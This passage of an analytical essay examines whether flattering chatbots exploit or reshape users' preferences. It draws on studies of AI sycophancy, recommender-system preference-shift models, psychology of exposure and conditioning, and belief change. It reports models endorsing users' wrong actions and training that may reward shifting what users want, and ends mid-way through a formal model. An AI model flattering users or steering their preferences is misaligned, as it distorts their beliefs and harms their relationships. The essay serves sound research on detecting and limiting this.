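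Flattery could work in a similar way, since participants in the experiments Hedrih describes saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. Someone could ask for an unbiased chatbot in 2023 and sincerely endorse that request in 2025, whether he now rewards far more flattery than before or has rewarded the same amount throughout. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between experienced and inexperienced users in how closely their priorities matched their ratings. But they measured each person's priorities only once, so they couldn't test whether these changed with use.

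*PRISM-X* also contains evidence that doesn't depend on people endorsing their own words. Kirk and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one that adapted to each person. In 2025, the returning participants talked to both versions and the original model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.33 points higher than the original and the personalised version 5.78 points higher. The small gap between the two versions suggests that much of what people liked was widely shared.

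The trained models were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after the researchers controlled for length and three other traits. It appears that training on people's 2023 ratings led a model to flatter more, and that people from the same group still rewarded flattery two years later.

The view predicts this continuity, although the taste for flattery looks modest. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so a half-point increase would account for only about one point of the trained models' advantage. Specific, tailored content was associated with ratings about twice as strongly. Some of the extra sycophancy may also have come from the trained models' longer replies, since longer replies tended to be more sycophantic. The results don't compare how strongly people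 rewarded flattery in the two years, so the taste for it could have doubled since 2023 or stayed the same.

Repeatedly satisfying an existing desire can also strengthen it. The Next Web's article describes an argument by the psychiatrists Ashleigh Golden and Elias Aboujaoude about people who ask chatbots for reassurance. Anxiety usually fades if people endure it long enough to see that what they feared doesn't happen. If a chatbot reassures them immediately, they don't learn this, so the worry returns and asking again becomes more automatic. The need for reassurance existed before the chatbot, but the chatbot helps maintain it and may make it stronger.

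The evidence for a prior taste is therefore fairly good, at least for agreement in general, but people who think chatbots change preferences can accept all of it. A chatbot could hardly strengthen people's taste for agreement if they disliked it from the start and never came back. Both views predict that many people will choose the flattering chatbot after three turns. The views differ on whether months of use would make the same people want flattery more than they otherwise would.

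## The view that repeated use changes what people want: the model from recommender systems

People who think chatbots change preferences assume that what people see repeatedly helps shape what they like. If so, a company that chooses how its system behaves also chooses, intentionally or not, how its users will change. Carroll and colleagues made this argument about recommender systems in 2022, but acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much harmful change happens in practice. They proposed a way to calculate how far a system shifts users' preferences from what they would otherwise have been, which is the quantity disputed in the debate over flattering chatbots.

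### Preferences as weights

In their model, a user's preferences at a given moment are a vector (a list of numbers) called *u*. Every item the system could show also has a vector, *x*, which describes its features. The item's value to the user is the product *u*·*x*, which is calculated by multiplying each number in *x* by the matching number in *u* and adding the results.

To apply this to a chatbot, suppose replies have only two features, candour and praise, and a user gives candour a weight of 0.6 and praise a weight of 0.4. A purely candid reply is then worth 0.6 to him, a purely praising one 0.4, and one that is half of each 0.5.

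Inferring *u* from people's picks requires a choice model, a rule connecting preferences to picks. Carroll and colleagues assume a standard one, the conditional logit model, in which people usually, but not always, pick what they value more. The probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the list multiplied by *e* to the power β(*u*·*x*), where β stands for how consistently the user follows his preferences. If our user sees one candid and one praising reply side by side, he picks the candid one 69% of the time when β is 4 and 55% of the time when β is 1.

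This assumption matters because a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a β of 1 would also pick the candid reply 69% of the time. A researcher who doesn't already know β can't tell from those picks whether the user has a mild preference and follows it closely or has a strong one and follows it loosely. Carroll and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the problem is nearly hopeless without it, and that earlier work had assumed far more, namely the whole process by which preferences change. When they tested their method with a somewhat mistaken choice model, its estimates stayed fairly accurate, although larger mistakes in the model made them worse.

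### Predicting the effect of a system nobody has used

The user's preferences are part of a wider internal state, which includes anything else that affects what he will do later, such as what he expects to see next. After each round, his new state depends on his old state and the list he has just seen, though the method doesn't require anyone to know how.

Instead, the researchers train a neural network on records of past lists and picks. From a user's history, the network estimates the probabilities of his possible current preferences, and the choice model uses these to predict his next pick. Training adjusts the network until the predictions resemble users' actual picks. If picks tend to drift in a particular direction after certain lists, the network learns that pattern.

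The researchers can then simulate a system they haven't released. They start from a user's history, draw a list from the new system, draw the user's pick from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. The average of many runs is a forecast of what users would come to prefer. The forecast is less reliable if the new system would lead users into histories unlike any in the records, so the records should ideally come from many different systems.

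A variant of the method fits the case of the man who fell out with his sister more closely. By the time anyone studies him, he has used the chatbot for two months, and it may already have partly shaped his preferences. A forecast that starts from his current preferences would miss this influence. The variant therefore uses his later behaviour to estimate his initial preferences, then projects what he would want now if he had used a different system all along.

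### Safe shifts and the distance *D*

A forecast that people's preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues chose some ways preferences might change that they were fairly willing to trust, called these "safe shifts", and treated large departures from them as a reason to investigate. They didn't try to define which changes in preference are good or bad. Their method is deliberately cautious and will sometimes flag a change that was good for the user.

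One candidate for a safe shift is no change, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. The authors call this very crude, since people change their minds for many ordinary reasons and nobody wants a system that works to prevent that. Their other candidate is the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how someone's preferences would develop if they could see everything available and take it all in. Nobody can do this, so the authors substitute a recommender that shows items at random.

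The distance *D* compares the preferences a system induced with the safe ones. Each item the user picked has a value under the induced preferences and a value under the safe preferences. *D* is the first value minus the second, summed over all the rounds, or Σ(*u*·*x* − *u*safe·*x*), and averaged over the randomness in what people pick.

Suppose that each praising reply moves 0.1 of our user's weight from candour to praise, until praise has a weight of 1, and that candid replies leave the weights unchanged. Over ten rounds, a chatbot that is always candid receives 0.6 approval a round, or 6.0 in total. One that always praises him receives 0.4 in the first round, 0.5 in the second, and so on up to 1.0 in the seventh and later rounds, for a total of 7.9. Ten praising replies would total only 4.0 by his initial weights. So *D* is 3.9, and almost half of the flattering chatbot's approval depends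 on the change it caused in his weights.

The flattering chatbot is behind the candid one for four rounds, level after five and ahead from the sixth, so a test lasting three rounds would favour the candid one.

A second user starts with the weights reversed, 0.4 for candour and 0.6 for praise. Praise now earns 9.0 over the ten rounds, compared with 6.0 if scored by his initial weights, so *D* is 3.0. The chatbot both serves a desire he already had and strengthens it. It would have earned two thirds of its approval even if he had never changed, and the other third comes from the change. For users like him, the question is how much a flattering chatbot exploits an existing desire and how much it shapes one.

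*D* measures how much of a system's success depends on a shift in the user's preferences. That is useful for judging the system, but *D* can mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of how much a person has changed, because it leaves out changes that don't benefit the system. Suppose a hard month at work leads the first user to weight praise at 0.6, while his chatbot stays candid. Each candid reply is now worth 0.4 to him but 0.6 by his initial weights, so *D* falls by 0.2 a round even though his preferences have changed.

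### What the simulations found

Because real preferences are hidden, Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. They represented each user's preferences, and each item, as a direction on a circle. An item was worth 1 to a user if it pointed the same way as their preferences and −1 if it pointed the opposite way. Users' preferences started at around 130°. The team made users' picks more consistent when their preferences were near 80°, and much more consistent near 270°. Consistent users more often pick what they value, so a system could earn the most engagement by shifting users' preferences to 270°.

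The users' preferences changed by a rule adapted from an economic theory of "chosen preferences". Each user expected future lists to contain items like the most common ones in the current list, and tended to adopt preferences that would make those future lists more enjoyable. A user who kept seeing football would expect more of it and so tend to start liking it.

The team compared a myopic system, whose reward depended only on the immediate response, with a long-term system, whose reward depended on engagement over the whole run. They also trained a long-term system with a penalty. Its reward gave equal weight to the value of users' picks under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones and those they would have had under random lists. The table gives the average totals, with *D* calculated by subtraction.

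| System | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | *D* from initial preferences | *D* from natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but its users picked items that had no value to them by their initial preferences. Users shown random lists drifted towards 80°, while the long-term system moved its users in the opposite direction. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and removed nearly all of the distance. The negative figure means that users of the penalised system picked items that were worth slightly more by their initial preferences than by their current ones.

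The myopic system also changed people's preferences, by about half as much as the long-term one, although its objective did not depend on what they wanted later. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reached a compatible result by mathematical analysis. Their recommender is designed to learn users' tastes as if they were fixed, but those tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The more it repeats what has worked instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarise their preferences. So a chatbot might change what its users want even if its training does not reward it for doing so, though whether real training does reward this is a separate question.

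In both studies, though, the researchers programmed the simulated users so that exposure would change their preferences. Carroll and colleagues also chose a set-up in which the long-term system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say this won't happen in every real setting. The results show that the method can detect a shift and that a penalty can limit it, but not that a real system has ever caused one.

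A developer working with real users would also have to estimate *D*. For the long-term system, the learned network estimated the distance from initial preferences at about 4.3, when the true figure was 7.57. It still ranked the long-term system as worse than the penalised one, so the method may be more reliable for comparing two systems than for measuring how much either has changed people.

### How exposure could move a taste

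The simulations can tell us about people only if their rule for how users change is realistic. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticized the other paper for borrowing its rule from economics without discussing whether it suits people using a recommender. This was partly self-criticism, because Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers. The team based its own rules on mere exposure, operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation, three effects from experimental psychology.

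Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions, and each extra viewing raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The corresponding rule moves *u* a fixed fraction of the way towards each item the user sees. The candour-and-praise example is a cruder version that uses a fixed step instead.

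In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones stayed the same. If praise resembles a very pleasant odour, repetition may do little to increase the man's taste for it.

His choice of confidant could be more open to change, since many people have no strong feelings at first about confiding in software. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that a five-minute supportive conversation with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. These people may simply have found the AI better than they expected. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that people's preferences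 did not shift when a language model questioned them about what they wanted, but the questioning was brief and meant to learn their preferences, not to please them.

In evaluative conditioning, people come to like a neutral thing because it appears together with something pleasant. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual standards of psychology. In the man's case, the chatbot would be the neutral thing and the praise the pleasant one, so conditioning could make him fonder of the chatbot without making him any fonder of praise.

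Operant conditioning, in which people repeat what brings them a reward, was originally a theory of behaviour. Curmei and colleagues admit that applying it to preferences takes an extra assumption. Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, provide some support for that assumption. In their experiments, participants pressed one key when they saw appealing food, which brought up an invented brand name, and another key when they saw unappealing food, which brought up a different name. This was meant to make them like the first name and dislike the second. Across seven studies with 1,071 participants, the likes and dislikes formed in such tasks mostly survived attempts to undo them, such as showing the food without the brand name afterwards.

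If chatbots work the same way, the man might stay attached to his after an update made it less flattering. But the experiments took about half an hour and used brand names and Chinese characters that meant nothing to the participants, whereas a man's feelings about his friends form over decades.

Social media is a closer comparison, because there too the reward is other people's approval. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, used more than a million posts to test whether likes influence posting as theories of reward learning predict. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* cites earlier research finding that people post more on the day after their posts receive more likes, but warns that such patterns are hard to trace to a single underlying process. A flattering chatbot might similarly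 reward the man for bringing it his troubles. He would then bring more of them, but this could be habit rather than a new preference for the chatbot over a friend.

Curmei and colleagues make conditioning depend on surprise. A user's preferences move towards an item that is better than he has come to expect, and away from one that disappoints him. When a simulated recommender kept offering the predicted favourite, users' enthusiasm rose until their expectations caught up. A slight disappointment then made them grow bored, and after a while the cycle repeated. The researchers know of no such cycle in the psychological literature and suggest that their formula may be at fault. The general point about surprise still seems plausible for praise, because a person learns less from praise when he knows he will get it whatever he says.

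Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure to fade and return to a baseline, works against a growing taste for flattery. In studies that Curmei and colleagues review, people's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days, and their enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2011) reviewed many studies in *Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events* and found that adaptation takes a different course after different events. In the simulations, adding a pull towards a baseline limited how far exposure could shift people's preferences, but did not cancel its effect.

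A shift caused by adaptation might also reverse. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their original preferences, and assumes that their opinions will drift back once they consume less. On that assumption, the man's old preferences would return if he gave up the chatbot for a while, though the conditioning experiments suggest that some of his new ones might stay.

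The view that repeated use changes preferences allows for people to want either more flattery or less. Exposure and conditioning could strengthen the desire for flattery, while adaptation could weaken it. People's desire for praise may also change differently from their desire to use the chatbot that supplies it.

Adaptation also reveals a problem with the 2022 model, which uses *u* both to explain what people pick and to measure the value of what they picked. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience again, from liking, the pleasure it gives. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which chatbots that sought a relationship with the user lost some of their extra appeal while signs of attachment grew. If the man seeks praise more but enjoys it less,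 a *u* fitted to his picks will show praise becoming more valuable to him.

### From a list of videos to a conversation

Several parts of the model carry over easily to chatbots. A chatbot's next reply, like a recommender's next list, depends on what came before, including earlier conversations if the chatbot has a memory. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs a forecast of how each would affect users. The distance *D* makes sense for anything that people can value differently before and after use.

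The model also helps to separate a change in users from a change in the system's information about them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest between 1 and 5 a.m. Compared with a randomly assigned control group, people eligible to see the clips used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. One explanation is that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content and gave them more after they responded to the clips. This fitted the evidence better than the explanation that the clips had given people a taste for celebrities.

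A chatbot could learn a user's existing preferences in the same way. Suppose it starts by giving candid replies to the second user, who weights praise at 0.6, and his reactions then train it to praise him. His approval rises from 0.4 to 0.6 per round. If praise doesn't change his weights, *D* is zero throughout, because he values every reply exactly as he would have at the start.

Chatbot replies are harder to describe than videos. Researchers can record a video's features in advance, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time, and two numbers can't capture what matters about it. Praise for a sensible decision would get the same score as praise for a disastrous one. A longer list of features may not solve the problem, since Chen and colleagues found that the qualities people said they valued hardly predicted which measurable features they rewarded.

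The user also writes half of the conversation. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined large collections of real chat logs and found that people's ways of using a chatbot change surprisingly little and depend a good deal on their first, fairly random attempts. If the man began by asking whether he was right to walk out, and has asked for verdicts on himself ever since, he will receive more reassurance than another man who began by asking how to apologise. This could happen even if the two men had the same preferences and used the same chatbot.

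There is also no agreed choice model for chat. A user who sees only one reply may rate it, rephrase the question, continue the conversation or close the window, and each action would need its own rule linking it to what the user wants.

The simulated users in the 2022 study also had to pick something from every list. Carroll and colleagues note that adding an option to choose nothing would fix this. Without that option, the model cannot represent someone who talks to a chatbot more and more often, which is a large part of what happened to the man.

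The baseline may be the hardest part of the model to apply to chatbots. A recommender that shows videos at random is easy to build and roughly neutral between them. A chatbot that produced words at random would be useless, and one that picked at random from its own possible replies would still have the leanings it acquired in training. An ordinary chatbot already tends to agree with users, and removing its validating language, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, requires deciding what counts as neutral.

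Another possible baseline is life without any chatbot, and using it could change the result a great deal. Suppose that talking to sympathetic friends instead would have shifted 0.05 of the first user's weight from candour to praise each round. Under those weights, the ten praising replies are worth 6.25. *D* therefore falls from 3.9 to 1.65, which means that more than half of the chatbot's apparent effect would have happened without it.

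Initial preferences are no easier to use as a baseline for someone in the man's position. He opened the chatbot on the night of the quarrel, when he wanted nothing to do with his sister. If researchers measured change from that night, they would count his calming down and ringing her as a departure from what he wanted.

The simulated users had beliefs only about what the system would show them next, whereas the man has beliefs about his sister, himself and whether the chatbot is a fair judge. Carroll and colleagues expect real changes in preference to depend on beliefs about the world too, and think that capturing this might take much more, and more varied, data. Beliefs also affect how to interpret the weights. If the man becomes convinced that the chatbot's praise is accurate, he will pick it more often, and a model that includes only candour and praise will give candour a lower weight,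 even though he may care about it as much as before and believe that he is getting it.

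## The views that beliefs change, or that no settled preference existed

Suppose the man who quarrelled with his sister has always wanted to treat her fairly, and after two months of reassurance from the chatbot he believes that he did. He feels no need to apologise, though he cares about fairness as much as ever. On what I'll call the belief view, the chatbot changed his beliefs but not his underlying desires.

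A more radical view is that he had no settled preference about the break until he talked it over with the chatbot. In that case, the chatbot had no preference to exploit or change. I'll call this the construction view, because it holds that people construct many of their preferences on the spot.

### Conviction of being in the right

The main evidence that flattery changes beliefs comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). In the study, 11 models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, a figure that combines three sets of prompts. In the first set, general requests for advice, people endorsed the person's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. Both gaps appear to be in percentage points, which would make the models more than twice as likely as people to endorse an action in this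 set. The second set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the forum had decided against them. The third set described potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed 47% of these acts.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. After eight turns, those with the supportive chatbot were more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship,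 by 0.49 points. The differences were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been supported.

The questions fit the belief view well. Participants judged whether their behaviour was right or wrong, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. Someone can agree that they should apologise without wanting to, so these questions mostly measure beliefs about the quarrel and one's obligations. The study did not report how much participants valued fairness or the relationship, so it can't show that those desires stayed the same.

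Flattery could also plausibly lead to false beliefs. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so participants saw less evidence against themselves. In one experiment, people who saw their adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced, which fits the idea that they treated its verdict as evidence. But in the same experiment, a reply influenced participants just as much when the researchers said it came from an AI, even though participants trusted it less. This is puzzling if flattery works by changing beliefs.

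The study had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* points out that it also had no group that didn't use AI. It therefore can't show how much the support raised people's conviction and how much the criticism lowered it. The team's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds that the team deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, where beliefs could change. The effect may be smaller when someone is clearly at fault and knows it.

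### How an open-minded person can be misled

Someone could be misled in this way without enjoying flattery or being biased in his own favour. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) imagine a user who updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. He tells the chatbot his hypothesis. An unbiased source would reply with evidence drawn from the world, and enough of it would lead him to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead replies with the kind of evidence he would expect if his hypothesis were true. If he mistakes this for independent evidence, he grows more confident whether or not he is right.

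Suppose the man thinks he is equally likely to have been fair or unfair. If he was fair, 80% of the relevant considerations would favour him, and if he was unfair, 40% would. Each favourable consideration therefore doubles the odds that he was fair. He tells the chatbot he was fair, and it offers three considerations in his favour. His confidence rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, and it would have risen just as much whatever had happened in the quarrel.

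If he had said he was unfair, the chatbot would have supported that instead. Batista and Griffiths prove that these shifts in belief cancel out across a large group of users if users state each hypothesis with the probability their initial evidence gives it. In symbols, if *d*₀ is the initial evidence and *d*₁ is what the chatbot supplies, the average of p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) equals p(*h* | *d*₀) for every hypothesis *h*. Individuals become more certain without the group as a whole getting any closer to the truth.

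To test this, the researchers told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to work it out with a chatbot. Participants guessed the rule in each of three rounds and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the chatbot gave them a new sequence between rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", a confirming chatbot might show them 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Some participants instead saw sequences from a fixed random list of even numbers, and others used an ordinary chatbot (GPT-5.1) with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

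Only 5.9% of people with the ordinary chatbot and 8.4% of those with the confirming one found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given random sequences. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 56.8 points with random sequences. So most of the gap in confidence arose because the random sequences made people doubt their guesses, while the ordinary chatbot changed their confidence little. The man's chatbot may similarly have preserved a conviction that his friends would have weakened.

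Praise doesn't seem to have been necessary for this effect. In another condition, the chatbot was told to make participants feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of them found the rule, which is if anything a higher share than with the ordinary chatbot. A user who asked a chatbot to stop complimenting him might still get one-sided evidence.

The game was abstract and had little at stake, and half the participants finished in under five and a half minutes. The comparison with random sequences was exploratory, and people who saw random sequences were more likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating. The planned comparison was between sequences chosen to confirm people's guesses and sequences chosen to contradict them. In that comparison, the difference in how many people found the rule could have been due to chance, but the difference in confidence was much clearer.

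One-sided evidence can also inform people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Yet people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations further from their initial leanings than people who decided without a chatbot. The paper's proposed explanation is that the replies, though slanted, contained enough useful information to outweigh the slant.

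In the number game, the chatbot could provide little besides examples. The man's case may be closer to that game than to the investment decisions, because a chatbot has a lot of information about investing, but its only information about his sister comes from him.

### Films that people expect to like

Recommender systems can also influence people by informing them. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. The experiment measured what users believed about films they hadn't seen. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three groups with similar predicted ratings. The site recommended films from only the first group. It asked users what ratings they expected to give films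 from the first and second groups, and how sure they were. It didn't recommend or ask about films in the third group.

The main analysis followed 1,006 users for up to six months. On the stricter measure of viewing, they watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Asking users about a film made them 0.2 percentage points more likely to watch it, and recommending it added another 1.8 points. A general change in a user's taste can't explain these differences, since it would have affected all three groups of films alike.

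Beliefs seem to explain part of the effect. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. On average, recommendations had no detectable effect on these beliefs. But when users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also made people more likely to open a film's information page. The researchers may have underestimated the effect on beliefs, because once people had watched a film, the researchers couldn't ask them again what they expected of it.

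If advice works similarly, a chatbot will change the man's beliefs most where he is unsure, perhaps about who started the quarrel. Film viewers soon find out whether the site was right, but he may never find out whether the chatbot was, especially if he stops speaking to his sister.

### Would a correction undo the effect?

If a false belief is keeping the man from his sister, correcting it should bring back his wish to make peace. There is some evidence that corrections can work this way. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about their education rested partly on mistaken folk theories, and correcting the theories changed the preferences.

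The closest test with a flattering chatbot is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a version that added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but neither detectably changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

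This seems to count against the belief view, because someone who learns that an adviser agrees with everybody should give its agreement less weight. But the warnings changed perceptions of the chatbot by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, so any effect on beliefs about the conflict would have been hard to detect. The team had also decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the results ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being in the right, the results were consistent with improvements of up to 0.19 with one warning and 0.20 with the other.

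Besides, a warning about the chatbot doesn't correct anyone's beliefs about the quarrel. It gives the man a reason to doubt what he has heard, but no information about what his sister would say.

The warnings did make people less inclined to use the chatbot again. This suggests that it appeals to people partly because they believe it is fair, which would help explain the man's choice of confidant. But participants still felt just as understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through those feelings.

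A better test would show a random half of participants the other person's side after the chat, then ask everyone what they believe and what they want. If the man accepts that he was unfair and wants to make peace, the false belief probably held him back. If he accepts it and still wants his sister gone, the belief can't be the whole explanation. If he rejects her account altogether, we learn little about his desires, because the correction hasn't worked.

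### Preferences formed on the spot

The belief view assumes that the man wanted something definite from his sister before he opened the chatbot. But psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for one. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. Another offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average.

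Players chose the safer bet and the riskier one about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose, but when they set a price, they seem to start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards. Economists who doubted the result repeated the experiment with larger incentives and stricter controls, and the reversals persisted. Researchers eventually eliminated them in markets where people decided repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency.

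It is hard to say which bet the players really preferred. Slovic concludes that, for complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, people have no "master list" of preferences to consult. They construct a preference when they are asked to choose, from whatever the situation brings to mind.

Ratings of chatbots may have the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in the 2023 PRISM data who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. One person scored an identical greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The first person probably had no preference about the greeting. The second may have found the answer balanced one time and evasive the next. These cases are extreme, though. In about 80% of the matching pairs,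 the two scores differed by less than 15 points out of 100.

On the construction view, the man's eventual preference may have depended on what the chatbot asked first. If it asked whether he deserved to be spoken to like that, he would think of his sister's insults. If it asked what he hoped their relationship would be like in ten years, he might think of her children. Either question could lead him to a sincere preference he didn't have before.

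The belief view and the construction view differ on what could change his mind afterwards. If he has a false belief, he needs to learn something new, but if he built his preference from the few things that came to mind, reminding him of something he already knows might be enough. He knows that a break would mean missing family weddings, for example, but he may not have thought about them that night. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies tended to leave out the other person. This fits both views, since the omission could have kept people from learning something new or from thinking of something they already knew.

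### Preferences that last

The construction view is harder to reconcile with preferences that stay the same for years. Most returning participants in *PRISM-X*, for example, still endorsed their old statements about what they wanted from AI. One reply is that people build the same preference each time from the same materials. Kanwal and Tran hold that momentary wants change easily but broad values tend to persist, so a man who values loyalty may reach similar conclusions about his sister whenever he thinks about her.

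Slovic's claim is also limited to judgments and choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The man has known his sister for decades and probably had firm wishes about her long before the quarrel, but confiding in software was new to him. The construction view is therefore more convincing for his choice of confidant than for his wishes about his sister or his taste for praise, which is probably lifelong.

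However, if the same materials reliably produce the same preference, the man's response to each way of raising the question was settled in advance. Similarly, the casino players had no single ranking of the bets, but they formed preferences in predictable ways. Before anyone offered them a bet, it was already likely that many would choose one and put a higher price on the other.

The distinction between shaping and exploitation can therefore still hold in a modified form. It still makes sense to ask what the man would have come to want if he had talked the quarrel over with a friend, and whether the chatbot led him to want something different. But it makes less sense to compare his present preferences with his initial ones, as one version of Carroll and colleagues' distance *D* does, because he may not have had any initial preference.

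### Better and worse ways to form a preference

Even if the man had no settled preference, some ways of helping him form one would be better than others. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) addressed a similar problem in surveys that ask people to put a price on things like clean air. They argued that survey designers should work as architects of people's values rather than as archaeologists uncovering them. Their method has people consider the parts of a complex value separately before combining them. Slovic also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view of doctors who ask patients to choose a treatment. A doctor's explanation of the options helps create the patient's preference, so MacLean thinks doctors should help create it consciously, without dominating the patient.

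Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how an AI system may influence people's preferences. It should avoid setting someone's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, and the person should be able to endorse the result later. It should not add to the factual errors that affect what they want. When it is unclear what the person wants, it should keep their options open. By that standard, a chatbot should be cautious about encouraging the man to send his sister a final message on the night of the quarrel, because he may feel differently in a week.

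The fifth limit restricts how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences. Like Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences with a baseline. They cap both the difference at each step and its sum over time. The right baseline depends on the setting. It might be a human tutor for an educational chatbot, or a sympathetic friend for the man.

The paper presents these limits as one possible set and leaves the thresholds and most of the measurements open. The test of later endorsement is weak on its own because it relies on the preferences the person ends up with. If two months of flattery have led the man to prefer life without his sister, he may sincerely approve of what happened. A chatbot that changed him completely could pass this test more easily than one that left him with doubts. The limit on total influence could rule out the first chatbot,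 but only if someone can estimate what he would have wanted had he never used it.

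## Whether training rewards a chatbot for changing its users

Training could favour chatbots that change what users want, even if the developer never intends it. If flattery serves desires people already had, their immediate approval is enough to explain why chatbots learn to flatter. But some people who think chatbots change preferences suspect that training also rewards the change, because users who have come to want what the chatbot provides are easier to please.

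Whether a chatbot changes its users, whether training rewards it for doing so, and whether it pursues that change are separate questions, and evidence on one is often weak evidence on the others. A chatbot changes the man who quarrelled with his sister if two months of its replies lead him to prefer it to his friends. Training rewards that change if the chatbot scores higher because his preferences have changed. The chatbot pursues the change if it selects replies in order to bring it about, for example by giving him a less pleasing answer tonight that will make him more dependent next month.

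### When the person who gives the reward can change

Researchers usually describe a system that learns from reward as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, receives a reward determined by a single fixed rule, the reward function, and moves to a new state. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change, because the people who supply the reward can change.

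Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set *S* of states of the world
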